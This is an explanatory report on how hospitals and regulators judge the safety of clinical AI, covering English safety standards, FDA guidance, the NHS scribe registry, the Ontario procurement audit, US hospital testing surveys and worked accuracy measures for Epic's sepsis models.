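# Can performance scores and logs show that clinical AI is safe?

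## What a clinical safety committee has to decide

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to issue warnings, give advice, write notes or converse with patients during care. Before a hospital or health service starts using such a tool, a group of its own people has to decide whether to allow it. The group's name varies, but this report calls it the clinical safety committee. The committee has to decide whether particular staff may use the tool for a particular task and group of patients. Approval for consultants writing up a cardiology clinic does not extend to junior doctors using the same software in the emergency department at night.

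Three kinds of tool show how different the harms can be. A warning system monitors the patient's record and alerts staff to possible problems such as sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. It can harm a patient by failing to alert staff, because nurses who are used to the alerts may wait for one. A patient whose sepsis the system misses may then get antibiotics later than he would have on a ward with no software. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), call this an error of omission, in which staff fail to act because nothing prompted them. They treat it as one result of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

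A note-writing tool listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that around 40 per cent of general practitioners in the UK use one. The danger may be that the draft omits something important. For example, a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft leaves it out, the doctor signs the note, and a month later a colleague relies on it and prescribes penicillin.

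A conversational assistant answers questions from clinicians and patients in ordinary language. Suppose a man having a heart attack describes his chest pain as indigestion. The assistant accepts this and suggests an antacid, so he stays at home. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has acknowledged that some users might not be able to recognise a wrong answer, and that a long exchange can move from giving information to directing what the patient does.

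### From a hazard to a residual risk

A hazard is a way a system could contribute to patient harm. For example, the tool could leave an allergy out of a draft note, and a later prescriber could rely on that note. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in this case at worst a fatal allergic reaction. Likelihood is how often the committee should expect that harm, which differs from how often the tool omits an allergy.

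Suppose, for illustration, that the tool leaves out one in every 200 allergies that patients mention, and that doctors reading the drafts catch four out of five of these omissions. One in 1,000 mentioned allergies would then be missing from the signed note, or 20 a year in a service where patients mention an allergy 20,000 times a year. How many of those 20 lead to a prescription for penicillin depends on whether the prescribing software keeps its own allergy list, whether a pharmacist checks the prescription, and whether anyone asks the patient again.

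The doctor's reading, the separate list and the pharmacist are all safeguards, and the risk that remains with them in place is the residual risk. In this example, they lower the likelihood of a reaction but not its severity. A manufacturer can measure the one-in-200 figure, but the four-in-five figure depends on busy doctors in a particular clinic and may well fall as they come to trust the drafts.

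The committee then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It cannot accept a risk only because nobody can reduce it further. Under the *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in east London, a significant residual risk may be unacceptable even when further mitigation is impractical, and staff have to document its nature, its severity and the reasons for leaving it unmitigated.

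### Accurate, useful, safe

Discussions of clinical AI often confuse accuracy, usefulness and safety. A tool is accurate if its outputs match a chosen standard on a chosen set of cases. It is useful if it improves anybody's work or health. It is safe in a particular setting if accountable people are prepared to accept the risk of harm that remains.

A tool can be accurate, useful or safe without being all three. A sepsis model can identify the right patients but be of no use if their doctors have already started treatment by the time it alerts. A note-writing tool can be popular because it saves each doctor an hour a day, yet omit allergies from the notes. A crude reminder system that suggests too many flu jabs is inaccurate but probably harmless, so long as a nurse checks the record before giving one.

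The committee also has to decide whether the tool is safe in its own hospital. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) questions whether a single assessment before sale offers enough assurance, because AI products may perform differently depending on the data, workflows, people and environments around them. A tool that was safe in the hospital that tested it may not be safe in one with sicker patients, a different record system or fewer nurses.

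A tool's usefulness matters to the safety decision because rejecting the tool leaves patients with current practice, in which clinicians also miss sepsis and write bad notes. A large benefit can justify accepting some risk, provided someone has first worked out what the risk is.

### Who supplies the evidence and who decides

Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which has the test data, the engineers and a commercial interest in the product. The buyer, usually the hospital's digital and procurement staff, collects this evidence and can add to it through local validation, which means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients and in its own workflow. A regulator, in the UK the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decides whether a company may market a medical device for a stated purpose. That decision is about the product in general, so the committee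 has to judge how the product will perform on a particular ward.

In England, a registered clinician called the clinical safety officer is responsible for managing a health IT system's clinical risks. Other arrangements vary locally. At ELFT, an NHS trust, each clinical system has a change control board, which the system's owner chairs and the safety officer must sit on. The board reviews the system's configuration, hazards, safety events and safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. At RDaSH, another NHS trust, the information governance group approves safety cases, and the safety officer runs workshops where operational and IT staff try to think of what could go wrong.

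### What the English standards require

England sets out this division of labour in two standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. The standards go back to 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and the current versions date from 2018.

DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to run a proportionate clinical risk management process, maintain safety documentation and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the main products of this work are a clinical safety case report and a hazard log. The log lists each foreseen hazard with its severity, likelihood, safeguards and residual risk.

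DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to do the equivalent work for its setting. It has to consider how staff will use the technology, check that the developer complies with DCB0129, carry out its own clinical risk assessment and produce evidence that it is managing the risks. This work continues through maintenance and decommissioning. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells organisations not to adopt technology that fails the standards.

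The two processes meet when the manufacturer passes some safeguards to the buyer, because it cannot control everything that happens in a clinic. Shahidipour calls these safeguards transferred risk controls. For a note-writing tool, a typical one would be "The clinician reads and corrects every draft before signing." The manufacturer only has to document this control, but the hospital has to make time for it in the clinician's working day.

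Buyers therefore need to see the manufacturer's reasoning, and DCB0129 entitles them to the safety case report. But ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires the manufacturer to disclose only the residual risks, in the instructions, manual or labelling. The manufacturer may keep the rest of its risk file private.

Shahidipour explains that the standards cover a software medical device when it forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system. They do not cover software that stands alone or is embedded in a physical device such as an insulin pump. On that reading, neither standard might apply if a hospital offers patients a self-contained symptom-checking assistant that is regulated as a device and unconnected to the hospital's records. The committee would still have to make the same decision,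 but it would have no right to the report.

NHS England states in its review that health and care bodies must at present only "have regard to" the standards, although NHS guidance for adopters describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since provided for a stronger duty, "must comply", in force from July 2025, and extended the law to IT providers in February 2026. Future revisions of the standards are likely to use these powers. NHS England also concedes that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, and it consulted on revising them until September 2026.

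Device regulation is also changing. A National Commission published 44 recommendations on healthcare AI in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them in October. This did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). One recommendation, described in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state who is responsible for each risk control. This would help with the handover problem.

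### The American arrangement

In the United States a great deal turns on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding reading of that exclusion. Software has to pass four tests to fall outside:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
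- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not direct the professional's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

Faruq and Deoras count software as a device if it detects stroke or sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But the agency still oversees the same tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, since a doctor in a hurry has little chance to question the prediction.

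Decision support aimed at patients or caregivers is a device, according to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some functions. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support, which the law does not count as a device, but the status of other note-writing tools is unclear. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, observes that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots.

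An American hospital may therefore be the only body outside the manufacturer that examines a note-writing tool before staff use it with patients. The same is true of software that suggests diagnoses to doctors, if it passes the four tests or the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

This may change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, which produces text and other content. The agency is considering grading risk by the device's autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output. It is also considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Hospitals would presumably do some of that monitoring. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance,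 and the more than 500 comments counted in RAPS's *GenAI* express conflicting views.

### Measurement and judgement

A committee in either country tends to see a few kinds of document. Some report a performance score, a number summarising how often a system's outputs match a chosen standard on a chosen set of cases. Some scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.

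Transcripts are the stored text of a system's inputs and outputs. They let a clinician read the exact words a patient or doctor would have seen in whichever conversations someone selected.

The hazard log lists harm that could occur, while the incident log records events that caused or nearly caused harm. A remediation log lists the faults people have found, the changes they made in response and the checks they did before closing each fault.

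In a direct safety judgement, accountable people start from the ways a tool could harm patients in a given setting and decide, with reasons, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They use scores, transcripts and logs where these are relevant to a particular harm. A safety case is one way to set out the judgement.

People who trust measurements more than a committee's judgment have good reasons. A second team can rerun a test and compare the results, whereas two committees given the same papers may well reach different decisions. A score does not depend on who spoke most confidently at the meeting or how much the hospital has already spent. Counting errors by age can also show that a tool does worse for older patients, which doctors who like the tool may never notice otherwise. Without data, an estimate of likelihood is a guess, however senior the person making it.

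Someone who puts judgement first can reply that a test contains only the situations its designers thought to include. Much of the harm comes from what people do with an output, which testing the software alone does not examine. A sample may also contain no very rare, very severe events. Measurement cannot settle what is acceptable either. In the allergy example, a person has to decide whether the clinic should accept the 20 defective notes found per year, and answer for that decision.

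The FDA's discussion paper compares evaluating these devices to evaluating doctors. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes it as saying that clinicians do not face "exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". They qualify partly through structured assessments of knowledge and reasoning. The agency envisions benchmark tests for software, followed by confirmation in clinical use. Both sides can use this comparison to support their case. Examinations are measurements, and patients are right to want doctors who have passed them. But a hospital that hires a doctor with excellent marks still has to decide which procedures she may do unsupervised, and it normally asks people who have watched her work.

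## How hospitals and buyers rely on documents

Few hospitals can watch clinical AI at work before they choose it. They usually start with files from the manufacturer, which include a price list, a safety case report, certificates, some accuracy figures and a demonstration video. Reading these is a sensible first step, but someone may later take a file as proof that somebody else has assessed the tool when nobody has.

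### A note-writing tool on its way to an English clinic

NHS England keeps a national registry of companies that sell ambient voice technology, the NHS's name for note-writing tools. The registry listed 19 suppliers at its launch in January, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026), and 23 by late April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026). NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 by 8 October 2026.

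The suppliers certify themselves. The public notice inviting them to apply, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), asks for about ten items. The ones that bear most on safety are:

- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard questionnaire for digital products, with the certificates it calls for
- a document on the tool's performance, including its accuracy, its limits and its biases
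- case studies or reports of benefit in the NHS
- a recorded video, three minutes at most, for each thing the tool can do
- a declaration about the tool's capabilities and performance, signed by an officer of the company.

Staff at a procurement hub then have two weeks to review the application. They check that it is complete, tell the supplier about errors or missing documents, and comment on the videos. If everything is there, the supplier joins the registry and the hub keeps the supplier's files for NHS buyers to consult. The published steps do not include running the software on a consultation. A three-minute video can show that a tool is able to write a letter, but not how often it leaves out an allergy. The notice does not name a common accuracy test either, so two suppliers may well have used different consultations and different definitions of an error.

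NHS England tells buyers on the registry page that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers and carries out only "preliminary completion checks". But the same guidance describes the registry as an "accepted list of suppliers", and a busy manager could easily read "accepted" as "approved".

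Under the guidance, the local organisation has to write its own safety case and hazard log, and ask the supplier how often the tool makes errors and omissions when the intended kind of clinician uses it. It should also confirm that the tool works with different accents. Once the tool is in use, the organisation should collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. These duties also apply during a pilot, which may last four months at most.

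Suppose a trust picks one of the 30 suppliers for its outpatient clinics. The procurement manager records that the company is on the registry. The safety officer obtains the manufacturer's safety case report and adapts its hazard log. The executives then receive a paper stating that the supplier is on the registry and the safety case is complete. Every statement in the paper is true, but nobody has checked whether the trust's doctors would notice a missing penicillin allergy when the waiting room is full.

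The regulator does not make up for this. In July 2026 the MHRA (2026) confirmed that a tool is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A tool that supports diagnosis, or places orders without a clinician's review, is a device. In its registry notice, last edited in February, NHS England still asks every supplier for registration in the lowest-risk class of device. The newer guidance limits this request to cases where registration applies. The difference matters less because manufacturers in that class mostly declare their own compliance.

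On the day the MHRA published its guidance, its chief executive and NHS England's digital chief wrote to trusts. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks boards to "assure themselves" that staff review the drafts, that someone checks any change in a tool's functions, and that contracts let the trust audit the supplier and deal with updates to the AI model. A board mostly does this by reading what its staff give it, so its assurance depends on someone in the trust having had the time and skill to check.

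### How often the local assessment exists

Often there is no record that anybody checked whether a digital health technology met clinical safety standards. For the study *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations in England. These were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and integrated care boards, which plan services for an area. The researchers asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used, and how many had a safety case report under DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers, and DCB0160, the standard for organisations that deploy the technology.

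Replies came from 204 of the 239, and 178 gave at least partial figures, which totalled 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a records system in use at 40 trusts counts 40 times. This is the right way to count because each trust has to assess its own use.

Among the 8,536 deployments for which organisations answered every question, about 70 per cent had no safety case report of either kind. In a slightly larger set of deployments, 17.3 per cent had both.

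The median organisation had both reports for 25.6 per cent of its deployments. The mean was 34.7 per cent, twice the share for all deployments. Both averages give a board with three systems the same weight as a trust with 600. The mean is higher than the overall share because the organisations with the most software had generally assessed the smallest part of it.

The survey covered all kinds of digital technology, so its results are not specific to AI tools. It also left out general practice, where many note-writing tools are in use. The widely quoted total of more than 10,000 deployments without assurance is an extrapolation from the 5,982 that organisations reported. But the real gap may be wider than the survey found, because some respondents defined health IT narrowly, with some trusts reporting only three systems.

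Two of the four researchers earn money from clinical safety services and would gain if the NHS bought more of them, which is a reason to be cautious about their recommendations. This conflict of interest matters less for the counts, because the organisations that supplied them had no motive to look worse than they were.

The presence or absence of a report does not show whether a system is safe. The 17.3 per cent is a count of documents, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not judge the quality of the safety cases. They know of some that were templates with a few words changed, and of others that one organisation had copied from another without adapting them to its own wards.

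Comments sent with the replies help to explain the numbers. One organisation does not ask for the manufacturer's report when it buys software, because suppliers should provide it by default, but it does not record whether they do. Another reviews older systems only when they change or after a serious incident. A national council of safety officers has argued that software with years of trouble-free use probably carries less risk. That is plausible, but Oskrochi and colleagues point in response to QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator. A coding error in one version went undiscovered for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

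The same research project produced a second paper in August 2026, with slightly larger totals but nearly the same percentages. BMJ Group, its publisher, gives 211 replies and 14,848 deployments but does not explain the change. Both papers draw on the requests of early 2025, so the increase does not reflect growth in software use. Late replies are the most likely cause, since the first paper's cutoff for replies was in June 2025 and the number of organisations claiming a legal exemption also rose from 36 to 37.

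The second paper adds data on staffing. According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, organisations had an average of 1.1 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers (median 1.0), with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards. The earlier paper put the average trust at 107 deployments, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer, which leaves less than three working days a year for each deployment. The actual time is probably lower, because most officers do this work on top of another job. Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who presumably has even less time for it. Officers typically get only 9 to 12 hours of training, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

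The researchers attribute the poor compliance to four causes that reinforce one another: organisations misunderstand the standards, oversee their software poorly, run ineffective assurance processes and treat the safety officer's role as an extra duty.

### The review of the standards

NHS England heard similar complaints from people who use the standards when it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. It reports that all of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and all found gaps, including in the governance of AI and the way complex systems interact. Participants also thought existing compliance tracking was too weak and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules.

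Many supported sorting products into tiers, with stricter requirements for riskier ones. This could be the most useful change on the list, because an officer with under three days per deployment could deal with a flu-jab reminder in an hour and spend the time saved on a sepsis alarm.

The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. NHS England has promised a report on the responses and a proposed approach to revision, but seems to have published neither by early December. The government accepted the National Commission's recommendations in a separate process, which does not settle what happens to the two standards.

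### How Ontario scored accuracy

A central buyer can check tools as well as collect documents about them. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, had clinicians examine the output of note-writing tools before it approved 20 vendors that doctors could buy from. A chapter in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers what the agency did with the results.

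Vendors first had to attest that they met certain mandatory requirements. Those that did went on to a second stage, where they needed 371 of 530 points. Accuracy of the medical notes was worth 20 points (4 per cent), a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30 per cent), and willingness to accept the agency's standard contract without changes was worth 53. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for accuracy and still win approval.

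For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then compared the notes with the recordings and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Twelve tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine produced hallucinations, which are statements the recordings did not support. For example, one note stated that the doctor had found no masses, though nobody in the recording had mentioned any. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

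Before approval, clinicians had seen a wrong drug in the notes, one of the clearest hazards a note-writing tool can present. This lost a vendor only a few points, which it could make up by having a head office in Ontario. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Two recordings are far too few to measure how often a tool makes such mistakes or to rank the 20 products. The tools will also have changed since, because the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025. But the test may have made the tools look better than they were, because vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

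Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave them enough. Vendors had passed the mandatory stage on their own attestation, which weakens this argument. However, the agency agreed to set minimum thresholds in future, require the results of bias tests and consider live demonstrations.

Press coverage focused on the hallucinations. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), written by doctors who use these tools, argues that it mattered more that the agency had relied on vendors' own reports without verifying them.

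The Auditor General cited England as a better example, partly because NHS England had told hospitals in 2025 to use only tools on the MHRA's register of medical devices. She treated registration as evidence that someone had assessed the tool for safety. But registration in the lowest device class relies heavily on the manufacturer's own declaration, so she seems to have given it too much credit, even though she is a critic of relying on documents for assurance.

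### Local testing in American hospitals

In the United States, the best national figures concern predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports on a study of 2,425 hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's survey in 2023. About 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44 per cent for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

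Federal researchers found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82 per cent had tested the models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

It would be easy to conclude that accuracy testing leapt from 61 to 82 per cent in a year. It did not. The 82 per cent includes any hospital that had tested even a few of its models, and on that basis the 2023 figure was already 80. The 61 per cent is close to the federal figure for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. The like-for-like comparison, from Chang and colleagues, is this:

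| Hospitals using predictive models that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, in at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |

Hospitals probably did begin to test more of their models for accuracy and bias, because the questions about both appear to have stayed the same. Some caution is still needed because the response rate fell from 58 to 51 per cent. The reported rise in use, from 66 to 71 per cent on the federal count, is less certain because the question changed. In 2023 hospitals chose from a single list of model types, and in 2024 they answered yes or no for each type.

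These figures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The survey asked whether anyone had evaluated the models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because a larger hospital in the same group had run the test. Accuracy meant measures such as sensitivity and specificity, the shares of true cases and non-cases that a model classifies correctly. A hospital could have calculated both without anyone checking how a night nurse responds to repeated alarms. In 2024, 15 per cent of hospitals did not know whether their models had been tested for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

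Small and independent hospitals are the least likely to run local tests of their models, though they have the most reason to. In 2024, 76 per cent of hospitals belonging to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Among independent hospitals, the share fell from 44 to 41 per cent. Paige Nong, who led the study that McDill describes, points out that poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, and that the developers may have designed these for quite different patients.

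### Why documents take over

Direct assessment takes a lot of staff time, even at a rich institution. Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, has more than 100 live uses of AI and an independent assurance lab to examine the riskier ones, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. The lab tests a tool for performance, bias and possible harm before it goes live, makes a recommendation to the governance team and monitors the tool afterwards. For a single tool, staff may have to map the clinical workflow, design and run an evaluation, and set up the monitoring. Mount Sinai is now trying a commercial platform, Signal 1, to see whether it can reduce this work without lowering quality.

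Inova Health, a system in Virginia, uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, which would double the total in half a year. Its staff used to collect information from vendors in Word documents and keep the inventory in spreadsheets. The leader who sponsored a tool also filled in its ethics assessment, so the person who most wanted the tool was the one judging it.

Inova has since worked with Signal 1 on standard sets of measures. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, estimates that these cover about 95 per cent of what is needed to monitor a typical application, and staff add the rest. Inova is a partner in developing the product. Even if he is right, the remaining 5 per cent probably includes the peculiarities of a particular ward, such as having no pharmacist at weekends. The standard sets are worthwhile if staff use some of the time they save to monitor these local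 differences.

Manufacturers also control most of the information, and even what they share can be hard to use. Inova received performance reports from its vendors, but each covered a single feature in its own way, so staff could not easily compare them. Hospitals have less power to demand better information when the vendor also supplies their patient record system, as it does for 80 per cent of American hospitals with predictive models. A hospital is unlikely to replace its record system because the supplier gave a vague answer about one model.

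Public buyers also like documents because they have to treat bidders alike and explain to the losers why they lost, and a table of points helps with both. They can easily give consistent marks for a certificate or a signed contract. Marking 20 companies on whether a tired doctor would notice the wrong drug is much harder, and a losing bidder could dispute every mark. A points table therefore pushes buyers towards things they can count, though Supply Ontario's decision to value local presence so highly was a policy choice that scoring did not force.

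Finally, every party can say that someone else is responsible. NHS England leaves assurance to the trust, the trust relies on the manufacturer's safety case, and the manufacturer relies on the doctor to read the draft. In Ontario, official guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the tools were not required to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General wants confirmation to be compulsory, and Supply Ontario has agreed to look into it. This might help a little, but a doctor who is running late can tick the box without reading the note, and the hospital will then have a record of a check that didn't happen.

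### What a small hospital gets from standard documents

Standard documents still help small hospitals and general practices, which have no assurance lab and would otherwise have little to go on except the sales pitch. A practice manager can ask for the DCB0129 safety case report and turn away a supplier that has none. The request takes five minutes and needs no statistics. Organisations can also have the full set of documents for all their tools. In the English survey, 13 had both reports for everything they used, including one with 50 deployments.

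This kind of check works better for rejecting tools than for approving them. Oskrochi and colleagues consider a missing safety case a sign of poor practice, but they do not accept that having one reliably indicates good risk management. A small hospital can therefore use the documents to shorten its list of tools, but not to make the final choice.

Standard requirements also let some of the work be done once for everybody. Ontario's two recordings gave the buyer findings that no single family practice would have had time to produce, and the failure was that those findings counted for so little. The English survey researchers now want central assessment combined with local management of risk, which seems sensible. One competent team could check whether a tool drops an allergy from a clear recording for both Leeds and Cornwall, since the question is much the same in each place, but whether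 anyone would catch the omission depends on the clinic. A small hospital with only a day to spare would do better to spend it watching how its doctors check drafts than rereading the supplier's accuracy figures.

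## Accuracy scores for warning systems: the Epic sepsis models

The sepsis models from Epic Systems show how much a committee can learn from accuracy measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Epic is the largest supplier of patient record systems to American hospitals, and hundreds of those hospitals run its sepsis models. Outside researchers have tested the models many times, with results ranging from excellent to worse than chance, partly because Epic replaced the first model and partly because the researchers calculated accuracy differently.

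### From a patient record to an alert

Epic's current model, version 2, gives each adult patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nursing assessments. Epic trained it on past admissions, so a patient whose record resembles those of earlier sepsis patients gets a higher score.

The hospital then chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 but leaves the final choice to the hospital. A lower threshold gives earlier alerts, as an Epic spokesperson points out in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). A lower threshold also catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

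Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this trade-off at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system. At a threshold of 9, version 2 caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and 11 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At a higher threshold, it caught only 60 per cent of cases, but 20 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Setting the threshold in the software is therefore a safety judgement about how many checks on patients without sepsis are worth making to find one more case.

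### The measures, worked through on 10,000 admissions

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston that belong to Tufts Medicine. Sepsis developed in 3.3 per cent of hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25 the model had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent. Applied to 10,000 admissions, those rates give:

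| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 205 | 1,199 | 1,404 |
| No alert | 125 | 8,471 | 8,596 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

The main measures are ratios of these numbers:

- Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ all patients with sepsis = 205 ÷ 330 = 62%
- Specificity = patients without sepsis and without an alert ÷ all patients without sepsis = 8,471 ÷ 9,670 = 87.6%
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 205 ÷ 1,404 = 14.6%
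- Negative predictive value (NPV) = patients without sepsis and without an alert ÷ all patients without an alert = 8,471 ÷ 8,596 = 98.5%

So a model with a respectable sensitivity and specificity is wrong in about six alerts out of seven. This happens because patients without sepsis outnumber the others by 29 to 1, and even a small error rate among so many people produces a lot of false alarms. The general formula makes the role of prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, explicit:

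PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the hospital switches on the same model in a unit where only 1 per cent of patients develop sepsis. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and the model flags 62 of them. It also flags 12.4 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 1,228 people. The PPV is 62 ÷ 1,290, or just under 5 per cent. About one alert in 21 is now true, compared with one in seven before, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

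Both measures also vary between groups of patients. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 caught 62 per cent of sepsis cases overall but only 35 per cent in patients under 34, though that group had just 54 cases. Among patients over 69, it caught 67 per cent of cases but also flagged almost a third of those without sepsis, compared with 12.4 per cent across all ages.

NPV is the measure most likely to give a committee false reassurance. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a test of Epic's separate model for children, covering 166,943 emergency department visits. Only 189 of the children had sepsis. The model identified 36 per cent of them, with a PPV of 3 per cent and an NPV of 99 per cent. According to the article, this NPV means clinicians can be nearly certain that a child without an alert is not septic. They could be just as certain without the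 model, because 99.9 per cent of the children did not have sepsis. Epic objects that the researchers used different criteria for sepsis from the model's and that each hospital configures the model for its own patients, but neither objection makes the NPV more informative.

### Ranking and calibration

All four ratios depend on the threshold. AUROC summarises how well a model ranks patients across every possible threshold. Take one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

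AUROC = P(case scores higher than non-case) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

The example contains 330 × 9,670 such pairs, about 3.2 million. An AUROC of 0.86 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in roughly 86 per cent of them. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold falls.

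A model's AUROC depends heavily on who the non-cases are, though people often treat it as a fixed property of the model because prevalence does not enter the formula. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.89 across all the hospital visits they studied, but in 68 per cent of those visits the emergency department sent the patient home. A model can easily rank a patient with pneumonia above one with a sprained ankle. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, for whom doctors would presumably most want help, the AUROC was 0.75.

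A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If such a model gives 100 patients a 20 per cent risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. In symbols, P(sepsis | predicted risk = r) = r for every value of r. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer halved every score from a well-calibrated model, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but the predicted risks would be too low.

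Epic's score looks like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. In their data the PPV never rose above 50 per cent, even at high thresholds that few patients reached. A junior doctor who concluded from a very high score that the patient probably had sepsis would be wrong at least half the time.

### Why version 1 scored so differently outside Epic

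Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the threshold they used, the model flagged 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases.

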